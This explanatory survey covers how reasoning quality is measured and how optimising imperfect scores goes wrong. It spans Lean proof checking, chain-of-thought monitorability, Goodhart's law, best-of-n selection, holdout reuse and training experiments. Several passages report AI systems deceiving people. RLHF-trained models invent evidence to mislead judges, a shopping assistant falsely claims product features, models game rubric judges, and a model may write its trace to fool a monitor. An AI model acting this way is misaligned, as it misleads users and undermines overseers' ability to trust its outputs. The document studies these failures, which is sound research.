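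Wrong reference answers also occur by accident. Yeadon and colleagues found faults in 16 of the 99 HLE reference answers they reviewed closely. Evaluators who want to know whether a model can check an argument should therefore also test it without the reference answer.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant avoids the problem of persuasive wording. In Lean, the most prominent one, people or models write a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks whether the proof derives the theorem from the axioms.

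On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, and had been open since 1859. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out, there was no paper, only Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, puts the code at about 17 million lines. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it. Their checks correspond to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release:

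- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

The first question needs human judgement. If someone defines a leap year in Lean as any year divisible by 4, Lean will accept a proof that 1900 was a leap year, because every step is valid even though the definition is wrong. For the Riemann hypothesis, the proof had to match the statement in Mathlib, so people could check the meaning of the theorem without reading 17 million lines.

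Lean doesn't check whether a proof is readable or concise. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version of the proof runs to 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge expects most of the material to be unnecessary. A proof would still pass with a thousand true lemmas that nothing else uses. A program can find those by tracing which results the final theorem depends on. A long detour is harder to find because the theorem does depend on it, so someone has to think of the shorter route.

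Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years. Other AI proofs are easier to approach. For example, OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 came as a 111-page paper with a partial machine-checked proof (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Most of what chatbots write, such as an email or advice about a job offer, can't be put into Lean.

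### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

A trace that explains its reasoning well should help someone else solve the problem. *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested this with 99,528 traces (the abstract gives 90,000) from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and the word puzzle Connections. The researchers gave a weaker "student" model the beginning of a trace, asked it to continue to an answer, and repeated this with longer and longer beginnings.

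Transfer utility is the student's average accuracy over all these beginnings. If the student is right 20% of the time after the first fifth of each trace, 40% after two fifths, and so on up to 100% after the whole trace, the transfer utility is 0.6. A trace that opens with the answer could score close to 1 without explaining anything, so the researchers added a second score, which is higher when the points where the student first succeeds are spread evenly along the traces.

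GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models (82%) but came 11th on transfer utility. Llama-Nemotron-Nano was the least accurate (49%) and came first. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy and legibility pull against each other, but the evidence is weak:

- The rank correlation was −0.47 (the conclusion gives −0.43). With 12 models, it would have to reach about −0.59 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.
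- DeepSeek-R1 was second on accuracy and third on transfer utility.
- On the score for even spread, the correlation with accuracy was positive (0.46).
- Each model's score covers only problems that it answered correctly. Llama-Nemotron-Nano solved fewer problems, and if those were the easier ones, students would do better on them whatever the trace was like.

The study also compares transfer utility with the scores of two reward models on the 902 problems that all 12 models solved, and finds almost no relationship. Ranking the models on those problems alone would be a fairer test of the link between transfer utility and accuracy.

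*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a model judge and a different definition of legibility. The researchers wanted to know whether a person monitoring a model for dangerous intentions could follow its trace. The judge grades legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the user could read and follow the text, even if the reasoning is confused. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the answer. The researchers graded only correct answers to hard questions, where a model probably needs to write out its reasoning, and converted the grades to percentages.

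| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

Emmons and colleagues checked the judge by damaging good traces. Scrambling or encoding the text lowered the legibility grade, and removing paragraphs or an important step lowered the coverage grade. The judge can therefore detect crude damage, but scores this close to 100 are weak evidence of which model writes better traces.

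GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7 for legibility here but came second to last on transfer utility. Both results can be right, because a reader with the user's expertise can fill gaps that a student model with 1 to 4 billion parameters could not.

Neither grade penalises verbosity or wrong turns, because a monitor can read extra text but needs the incriminating step to be present. A developer who rewarded coverage in training would need to add such a penalty, since *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) warns that rewards of this kind otherwise encourage padding.

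### Needless reasoning on easy questions

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models reason when they hardly need to. Its 1,460 easy questions include "If a steel rod is 1 meter long, what is its length in centimeters?" Of these, 1,327 are general questions, kept only if Llama 4 Maverick, which doesn't write a separate reasoning trace, answered them correctly eight times out of eight. The rest are easy problems from MATH.

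On these questions, the traces averaged 154 tokens for GPT-OSS-120B, 235 for OpenAI's o3, 1,588 for Qwen3-8B and 3,303 for Magistral Small. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 95.9% to 98.1% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 97.4% to 99.3%, which cut Claude's errors by almost three quarters. Aggarwal and colleagues describe this as reasoning that doesn't improve performance, which is only roughly true. Whether Claude's gain is worth about 700 extra tokens per question depends on how much a mistake matters.

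The main score for easy questions combines accuracy with length. A wrong answer scores 0. A correct answer with *n* tokens of reasoning scores 1 − *n*/1000, or 0 if *n* is above 1,000, so a correct answer after 300 tokens scores 0.7. Qwen3-8B scored 95.8 out of 100 without reasoning and 16.3 with it, although it made fewer mistakes when it reasoned. The score counts only tokens in the reasoning trace, so a model could improve its score by moving the same reasoning into the answer.

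The researchers balance this with a set of hard problems, on which reasoning raised Sonnet 4's accuracy from 32.1% to 58.3%. Several methods of cutting needless reasoning improved results on one set and worsened them on the other. The token counts are out of date because all the models are from 2025 or earlier. However, a length target tuned on easy questions could still remove reasoning needed for hard ones.

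### Deleting, shortening and replacing steps

An evaluator can change a trace and have the same model continue from there to test which steps it needed, which a token count can't show. If the evaluator cuts off the second half, asks for the answer and gets the same one, the model could already reach it by the halfway point. Deleting one step tests whether the model needed that step. To test faithfulness, Nwadike and colleagues suggest replacing a correct number with a wrong one, which tests whether the model uses what it wrote.

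Models don't always give the same answer twice, so each version needs many runs. Suppose a model is right in 18 of 20 runs with a step and 11 of 20 without it. The difference is 0.35 and its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/20 + 0.55 × 0.45/20), or about 0.13, so the step probably helped.

Deleting a step might cause mistakes even if the model didn't need its content, because the deletion leaves an abrupt gap unlike anything the model would write. Evaluators can estimate the gap's effect by deleting other steps of the same length, or by filling the gap with neutral text.

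An unchanged answer can mislead too. Suppose a trace about the year 1900 contains two separate calculations showing that 400 does not divide 1900. Deleting either one leaves the other, so the answer stays the same. A test that removes one step at a time would therefore class both as filler, even though deleting both might change the answer.

The published tests described above come close to this, but neither shows what the original model needed. Roytburg and colleagues shortened traces but had a weaker model continue them. Emmons and colleagues deleted steps only to see whether a judge would notice.

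A step that looks redundant to a reader may still affect the model's answer. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the results of earlier ones. Restating the problem therefore gives the model more computation before it answers, and may make a condition easier to use. Rechecking a sum can improve the answer only when the sum was wrong, so an evaluator would have to remove such checks across many problems to see their benefit.

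Repetition in a reasoning trace may also help other models that use it. Roytburg and colleagues counted a step as redundant if its meaning was very close to that of an earlier step. In traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and OpenReasoning-32B, 23% to 26% of steps were redundant, yet these models ranked third, fourth and second, respectively, on transfer utility.

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes PRMBench, a benchmark that includes 200 items testing whether a checker can spot redundant steps. According to Pandit and colleagues, a language model inserted PRMBench's faults into correct solutions. Those solutions were complete without the added steps, so removing them is safe. Repetition that a model produces while it is still working out the answer may not be safe to remove.

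## What theory says about optimising an imperfect score

A developer could use any of the measures described so far, from word lists to step checkers, to pick outputs or train a model. All of them contain errors. The damage depends on the kind of error and on how the developer uses the score, and simple mathematical models help explain both.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy because of optimisation, and describes four variants.

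Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. If an evaluator keeps the answer that a model judge graded highest, that answer is probably better than average, but the judge has probably overrated it too. Every imperfect measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to correct for, because anyone who knows how noisy the score is can lower the winning answer's grade to compensate.

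Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the score outside the range in which people observed its relationship to quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, its scores may keep rising with length long after the extra words stop helping. Unusual outputs can also come from a different process than ordinary ones. Pathak and colleagues saw this in Phi-4-Reasoning, whose most confident traces often fell into repetition. These changes can be abrupt, which makes this variant harder to anticipate.

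In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with quality but does not cause it. Careful writers who check their work may also write "let me check this", so someone choosing among existing essays could use the phrase as a sign of care. A developer who rewards a model for the phrase will get more of the phrase, but not necessarily more checking. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that selection alone can cause the regressional and extremal variants, while the causal variant requires an intervention that changes how the outputs are produced.

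Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. If a website ranked chatbots by how often they used words on a list of filler, companies could tune their chatbots to avoid those words. The other party could also be the model, if it had its own goals and wrote its reasoning trace to satisfy a monitor. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because their GPT-3 series models weren't capable enough.

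*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that the regressional variant doesn't resemble what Goodhart's law was originally about. The second objection is fair, because Goodhart described a relationship that breaks down, whereas a score with simple noise remains a useful guide however hard someone selects on it.

### Why half of the gain can be real

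Suppose each output's score is its quality plus independent noise, and that both have the same bell-shaped (normal) distribution. An evaluator picks an output that scores 4 points above average. Because quality and noise have the same distribution, each accounts for 2 of those points on average, so only half of the apparent gain is expected to be real.

If the variances differ, the expected gain in quality is

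(gain in score) × Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*Z*)),

where *Q* is quality and *Z* is noise. Averaging the grades of three judges with independent errors cuts the noise variance to a third. If one judge's noise had the same variance as quality, the real share of the gain would rise from a half to three quarters.

A noisy score can still be worth using. Suppose each score is the sum of quality and noise, both with a standard deviation of 1, and an evaluator picks the highest-scoring of 64 outputs. On average, the chosen output's score will be about 3.3 above the mean and its quality about 1.7 above. Selecting with a perfect measure would yield quality about 2.3 above the mean, so the noisy score achieves about 70% of the possible improvement. The evaluator can correct the inflated score by rescoring the chosen output with a held-out measure whose noise is independent, since that second score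 will average about 1.7 above the mean.

In this model, choosing a higher-scoring output always raises expected quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that simple noise can't explain experimental results in which quality eventually fell as the score rose.

### Errors that a model can produce at will

A model can control the length of its answers but not the random variation in a judge's grades. Suppose a judge adds 1 point for every 100 words of padding, though each 100 words makes the answer half a point worse for the reader. If the model's ordinary answers differ by only a few words of padding, padding barely affects which answer scores highest. An evaluator who studied those answers would conclude the score was accurate.

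Training can push answers outside the ordinary range. For example, it can teach the model to add 400 words to every answer, which raises the score by 4 points and lowers quality by 2. Based on the estimated noise, the evaluator would have expected nearly all of the 4 points to reflect an improvement in quality.

Selection without training can also fail if a judge makes rare but very large errors. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge scores 999 outputs in 1,000 perfectly but overrates the remaining one by 20 points, whatever its quality. The table shows the effect of raising the minimum score, which is measured from the average quality of all outputs.

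| Minimum score | Share of accepted outputs that the judge scored correctly | Average quality of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 57% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.0 |

As the minimum score rises, fewer outputs are good enough to meet it, but overrated ones still pass. Once the minimum reaches 5, almost every accepted output is overrated, and average quality is back to its starting level.

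Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They compare light-tailed errors, whose extreme values are very rare, with heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common. Suppose the error is independent of quality. If it is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to its starting level as the minimum score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising. (The error in the table has a maximum of 20, so it isn't strictly heavy-tailed. Quality would matter again at minimum scores well above 20, but almost no outputs would reach them.)

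Developers often add a penalty to keep a model close to its original behaviour during training. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not help when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can achieve a very high average score by rarely producing an enormously overrated output. The penalty stays small because the model otherwise behaves as before. They don't claim that training would necessarily find this solution.

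*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where too much optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. The table is an example of the weak law. If the overrated outputs were 2 points worse than average, strict selection would lower the average quality of the selected outputs to about −2, which would be an example of the strong law.

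Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of error real reward models have. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is only mildly reassuring, because the proof that light tails are safe assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. Padding violates this assumption because the same words that inflate the score make the answer worse.

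A score with a fixed maximum, such as a grade from 1 to 5, rules out enormous errors, but once most outputs get a 5, the grade no longer separates good answers from padded ones.

### Best-of-*n* and the pressure it applies

In best-of-*n* sampling, a common way to optimise a score without training, a developer generates *n* outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. Researchers measure how strong this selection is with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the kept outputs with the model's ordinary ones. It is the average, across kept outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes each output. KL divergence is measured here in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and 0 means no change.

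The formula for best-of-*n* has a short derivation. Give each possible output a rank *u* from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest), so that an ordinary output is equally likely to have any rank. The best of *n* outputs ranks below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. Differentiating shows that selection makes an output of rank *u* *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average logarithm is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of ln *u*). For the kept outputs, ln *u* averages −1/*n*, so

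KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. The last column of the table shows how often the kept output outscores a new random one, which is *n*/(*n* + 1) if there are no ties.

| *n* | KL (nats) | Win rate on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |

These win rates measure score rather than quality. In the earlier example with equal variances, the highest-scoring of 64 outputs would outscore a random one 98.5% of the time but have higher quality only about 90% of the time. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* stresses that the success of best-of-N depends critically on the reward model.

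*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula is an upper limit, although many papers present it as exact. The formula is close to the true value when the *n* outputs are nearly always different. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, choosing the better one can at most double its probability. The KL divergence then never exceeds ln 2, or 0.7 nats, while the formula gives 3.2 for *n* = 64. In the paper's tests with real prompts, the formula was already inaccurate at around 20 samples for "What is the capital of France?" Developers who use such questions to measure filler may therefore apply less optimisation pressure than the formula suggests.

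KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar amount of optimisation. Some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting the score or quality, and a small, targeted change can affect both greatly.

A developer can also keep sampling until an output reaches a minimum score. If a fraction *w* of ordinary outputs would pass, Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence is exactly ln(1/*w*), and the developer needs 1/*w* attempts on average.

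### Selecting models that pass and training models to pass

The same formula applies when a team selects whole models. In the Alignment Forum post's example from the first section, with sound reasoners in place of aligned models, one training recipe in ten produces a sound model, and the test is right 90% of the time. A sound model is nine times as likely to pass as an unsound one, so a pass raises the odds that a model is sound from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50%. Since 18% of models pass, a team that tries recipes at random will need 5.6 attempts on average to get a pass. The selection pressure is ln(1/0.18), or 1.7 nats, about the same as picking the best of 14.

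If the team instead trains each model until it passes, the chance can stay at 10%. The post assumes that a small change can turn any unsound model that fails into an unsound model that passes. For example, if the test rewards traces that end by verifying the result, a model could learn to add a line saying it has verified the result. The post treats this outcome as likely rather than mathematically certain, because it depends on how training changes the model.

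The 50% figure depends on several assumptions:

- The team picks recipes at random and doesn't use earlier results to choose the next one.
- It keeps the first model that passes and doesn't look for the highest score.
- Each recipe has its own independent 10% chance of working.
- The test is fairly accurate and good recipes aren't too rare.

The last assumption matters a lot. If only 1% of recipes work and sound models are just twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being sound. The post acknowledges this case. Selecting with a poor test doesn't introduce the problem that training does, but it achieves very little.

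One commenter questioned the third assumption, since recipes from the same field are likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose sound reasoning is equally likely to be easy to train, with 19% of recipes working, or hard, with 1% working. The average is still 10%. A passing model is sound 68% of the time in the easy case and 8% in the hard case, so a team that continues until something passes has a 38% chance of a sound model, not 50%. The chance falls with each failure, from 50% if the first model passes to 25% if ten fail before one passes.

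The published reply expresses the whole comparison in one equation:

odds that a passing model is sound = (odds before the test) × (pass rate of sound models / pass rate of unsound models)

Training on a test usually makes the test less accurate, but it may raise the share of sound models. If it raised that share from 10% to 60% and made the test worthless, the team would have a 60% chance of a sound model, compared with 50% from selection. If it raised the share only to 30%, selection would be better. The reply also argues that a team that can afford only one training run can't discard a failure, so the share of sound models matters more to it than the test's accuracy. How often training on a proxy raises that share in practice is a separate dispute.

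### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

When a team uses test scores to decide what to try next, its models start to fit the particular items in the test. Bias in the measure is a separate problem, and replacing the items doesn't fix it, because a judge that scores flattery higher will do so on new items too.

Suppose a team chooses *k* models in advance and tests each on *n* random items, each marked right or wrong. A standard result limits the chance that any of the *k* scores differs from the model's true accuracy by more than ε:

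chance ≤ 2*k* × e^(−2ε²*n*)

With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, one model's measured score is within 4.3 percentage points of its true score. With 100 models, all the measured scores are within 6.4 points of their true scores. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models, *k*.

That result no longer applies if earlier scores influence later models. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on public leaderboards that shows why. A contestant submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each item. Each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On a 1,000-item test of whether proofs are valid, 100 random lists would produce a score of about 57%, and 1,000 lists would produce about 71%,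 although the true accuracy is still 50%. With *k* submissions and *n* test items, the gap between the score and the true accuracy grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), so a hundred times as many submissions can make it ten times as large.

Ordinary analysis can have the same effect even when nobody intends to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated data with 10,000 features and random labels, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. They picked features that correlated with the labels in both the training set and the held-out set (10,000 examples each). A classifier combining 500 of these features scored over 63% on the held-out set. A model developer does something similar by trying many small changes to a recipe, keeping those that raise the held-out score and combining them.

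One remedy is to reveal only whether each model passed, instead of its exact score. Suppose a team tests ten models this way on 1,000 items. There is one possible first model, then two possible second models (one for each verdict), four possible third models, and so on up to 512 possible tenth models, for a total of 1,023. The standard result for 1,023 fixed models guarantees a margin of error of 7.3 points. If the team sees exact scores, there are about 10²⁷ possible tenth models, and the guaranteed margin widens to about 18 points. These are worst cases, but they show why a test stays reliable for longer when it reveals only pass or fail.

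Dwork and colleagues developed this idea into a method called Thresholdout, which compares a model's average score on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, it reports only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget *B*. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. Thresholdout prevented the false 63% in the simulation with random labels, and still let the analyst find a good classifier in a second simulation with 20 informative features.

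To answer *m* questions to within τ, with at most a probability β of any failure, the number of held-out items must be on the order of

[ln(*m*/β) / τ²] × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}.

The first factor is the number of items needed if the team had fixed the same number of questions in advance. The second is the increase needed because answers can influence later questions, and it depends mainly on how often the team overfits, not on how many questions it asks. The number of questions can even grow exponentially with *n*. But the constants in the proof are so large that 100 questions, with a budget of 10, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, require about 55 million items. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their simulations and say that the proof's values aren't meant for direct use.

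Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler method, in which a leaderboard reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, a contestant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many models they submit. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) bases this on a "leaderboard principle" that researchers care only whether a model improved on the previous best. The Ladder therefore estimates the accuracy of only the best model so far.

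The Ladder's error is at most on the order of (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) for *k* submissions and *n* test items. With 1,000 items, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this limit by only about 12%, compared with a tenfold rise for an ordinary leaderboard under attack. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(ln *k*/*n*), even for models fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) narrowed the gap between these two limits with a randomised version whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^0.4 instead of 1/*n*^(1/3).

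Overfitting isn't always severe in practice. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboard of a photo-quality competition with 1,785 usable submissions, the ranking was almost the same as the original. They suggest that researchers who check only whether their latest model is well ahead of their previous best are already unknowingly following the Ladder's rule.

Small test sets are harder to protect. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a more aggressive attack that can cause severe overfitting even with the Ladder when the sample is small, because each new best score still reveals something about the hidden items. It proposes reporting an estimate from a random resample of the items instead of the actual score. Tests of reasoning quality are often small because expert labels are expensive. Kong and colleagues kept 94 proofs out of training,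 and TASTE has 92 pairs of proposals. By the standard formula, accuracy measured on 92 items has a guaranteed margin of error of 14 points at 95% confidence, even on the test's first use.

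## Experiments that train models on a quality score

Theory explains how a score can diverge from quality, but not how soon this happens with real language models or how much quality they lose. Researchers measure both by training a model on one score and checking its outputs with a second score that isn't used in training.

### Fitted curves for reward models

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human readers because they needed more comparisons than they could afford to collect from people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models, by best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results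 with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller reward model's score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas describe the gain in the gold score:

- best-of-*n* sampling: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

A larger α makes the gold score climb faster at first, and a larger β makes the gains run out sooner. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 outputs. The gain there is 1 standard deviation of the gold score. It is still 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and reaches zero only at 16 nats, or the best of about 24 million. With values like these, a developer who sets *n* too high mostly wastes computing.

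Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 outputs, then tested it on 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one chosen after seeing all the results.

Reward models stayed more reliable under optimisation when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

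The gold model's scores are not human judgments, so the curves show how one model's score diverges from another's. A developer also can't use the α and β values from these experiments for a different reward model, and fitting new values would require a second score that the developer trusts.

### Training on people's approval

Human approval is another score that training can inflate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which were which.

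The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how training affected their judgments. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Outputs people approved | People's error rate | Wrong outputs people accepted |
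|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' answers and programs were barely more correct than before. In the first row, people did worse than if they had chosen between the two answers at random. According to their feedback, the trained model selected or invented evidence from the passage and wrote arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programs were harder to read, and partly wrong ones could still pass every test the students wrote.

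The time limit explains some of this. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. But the problem also occurred with the reward model in the first row, which was trained on careful labels from people who had no time limit.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked at what preference training does to the content of answers. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without regard to their truth, and measure four forms of it:

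- empty rhetoric: flowery language that adds no substance, such as a car that "combines style, charm, and adventure"
- weasel words: vague qualifiers, such as "many experts say"
- unverified claims: confident statements without evidence
- paltering: true statements chosen to mislead, such as a fund's strong past returns without its risks

Empty rhetoric is filler by almost any definition, while the other three forms are also failures of reasoning or honesty. Liang and colleagues report that preference training made several of these forms worse and made paltering both more frequent and more harmful. They used a model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to label the texts. People agreed very little with one another about the same texts (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.03 to 0.18), although o3-mini matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time.

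A second experiment provides stronger evidence because each claim was true or false. A model acted as a shopping assistant with a list of product features that the customer couldn't see. The customer asked for a particular feature, and the researchers varied the information about it in the list. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

| The list said | Before training | After training |
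|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training had rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same features suggested that it still had the information but had become less likely to report it.

When the list gave no information, the share of answers that disclosed this fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. A filler metric could easily score this drop as an improvement, because "Yes, it supports 5G" is shorter and has fewer hedges than an honest answer. The models were small and the reward was crude, so these rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

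### Training on a rubric

An overall preference gives a model little indication of what was good or bad about an answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a checklist instead. A model judge marks whether each criterion is met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first two, its reward is 0.8. Scale Labs reports that this improved results by up to 28% relative to training on simple overall grades on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A developer could also apply a rubric to the reasoning trace, but rewarding the trace can make it less informative.

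In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways training on rubric scores can go wrong. The judge may give credit for a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

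Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

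Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things an answer only implied, or gave credit for addressing the right general topic. A rubric writer could reduce the first kind of mistake by splitting a criterion such as "gives the dose and warns about side effects" into two.

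The second problem remained even with the stronger judge. When the panel compared the medical model's answers from before and after training using the rubrics, it preferred the later answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the earlier answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the panel's ratings without rubrics changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
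| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Model judges often favour longer answers, so this bias can't easily explain the result. A more likely cause is the content of the rubrics. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and under 9% went to checking whether claims were true or penalising unwanted content. Rubric writers can list ten facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways to pad it. During training, the answers became longer and included more claims, both true and false. Mahmoud and colleagues present this link as a correlation and didn't test whether adding penalties would fix the problem.

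HealthBench scores alone would not have revealed this problem, because with the stronger judge the model's score was still improving at the end of training. HealthBench's rubrics also give 76% of their weight to things an answer should contain, so they reward much the same behaviour as the training did and are a weak check on what the training reward misses.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to write what the rubric rewards. In all four main runs, this closeness tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the scores' peak. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training with a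 weak judge, but it can't detect a fault that the rubric omits.

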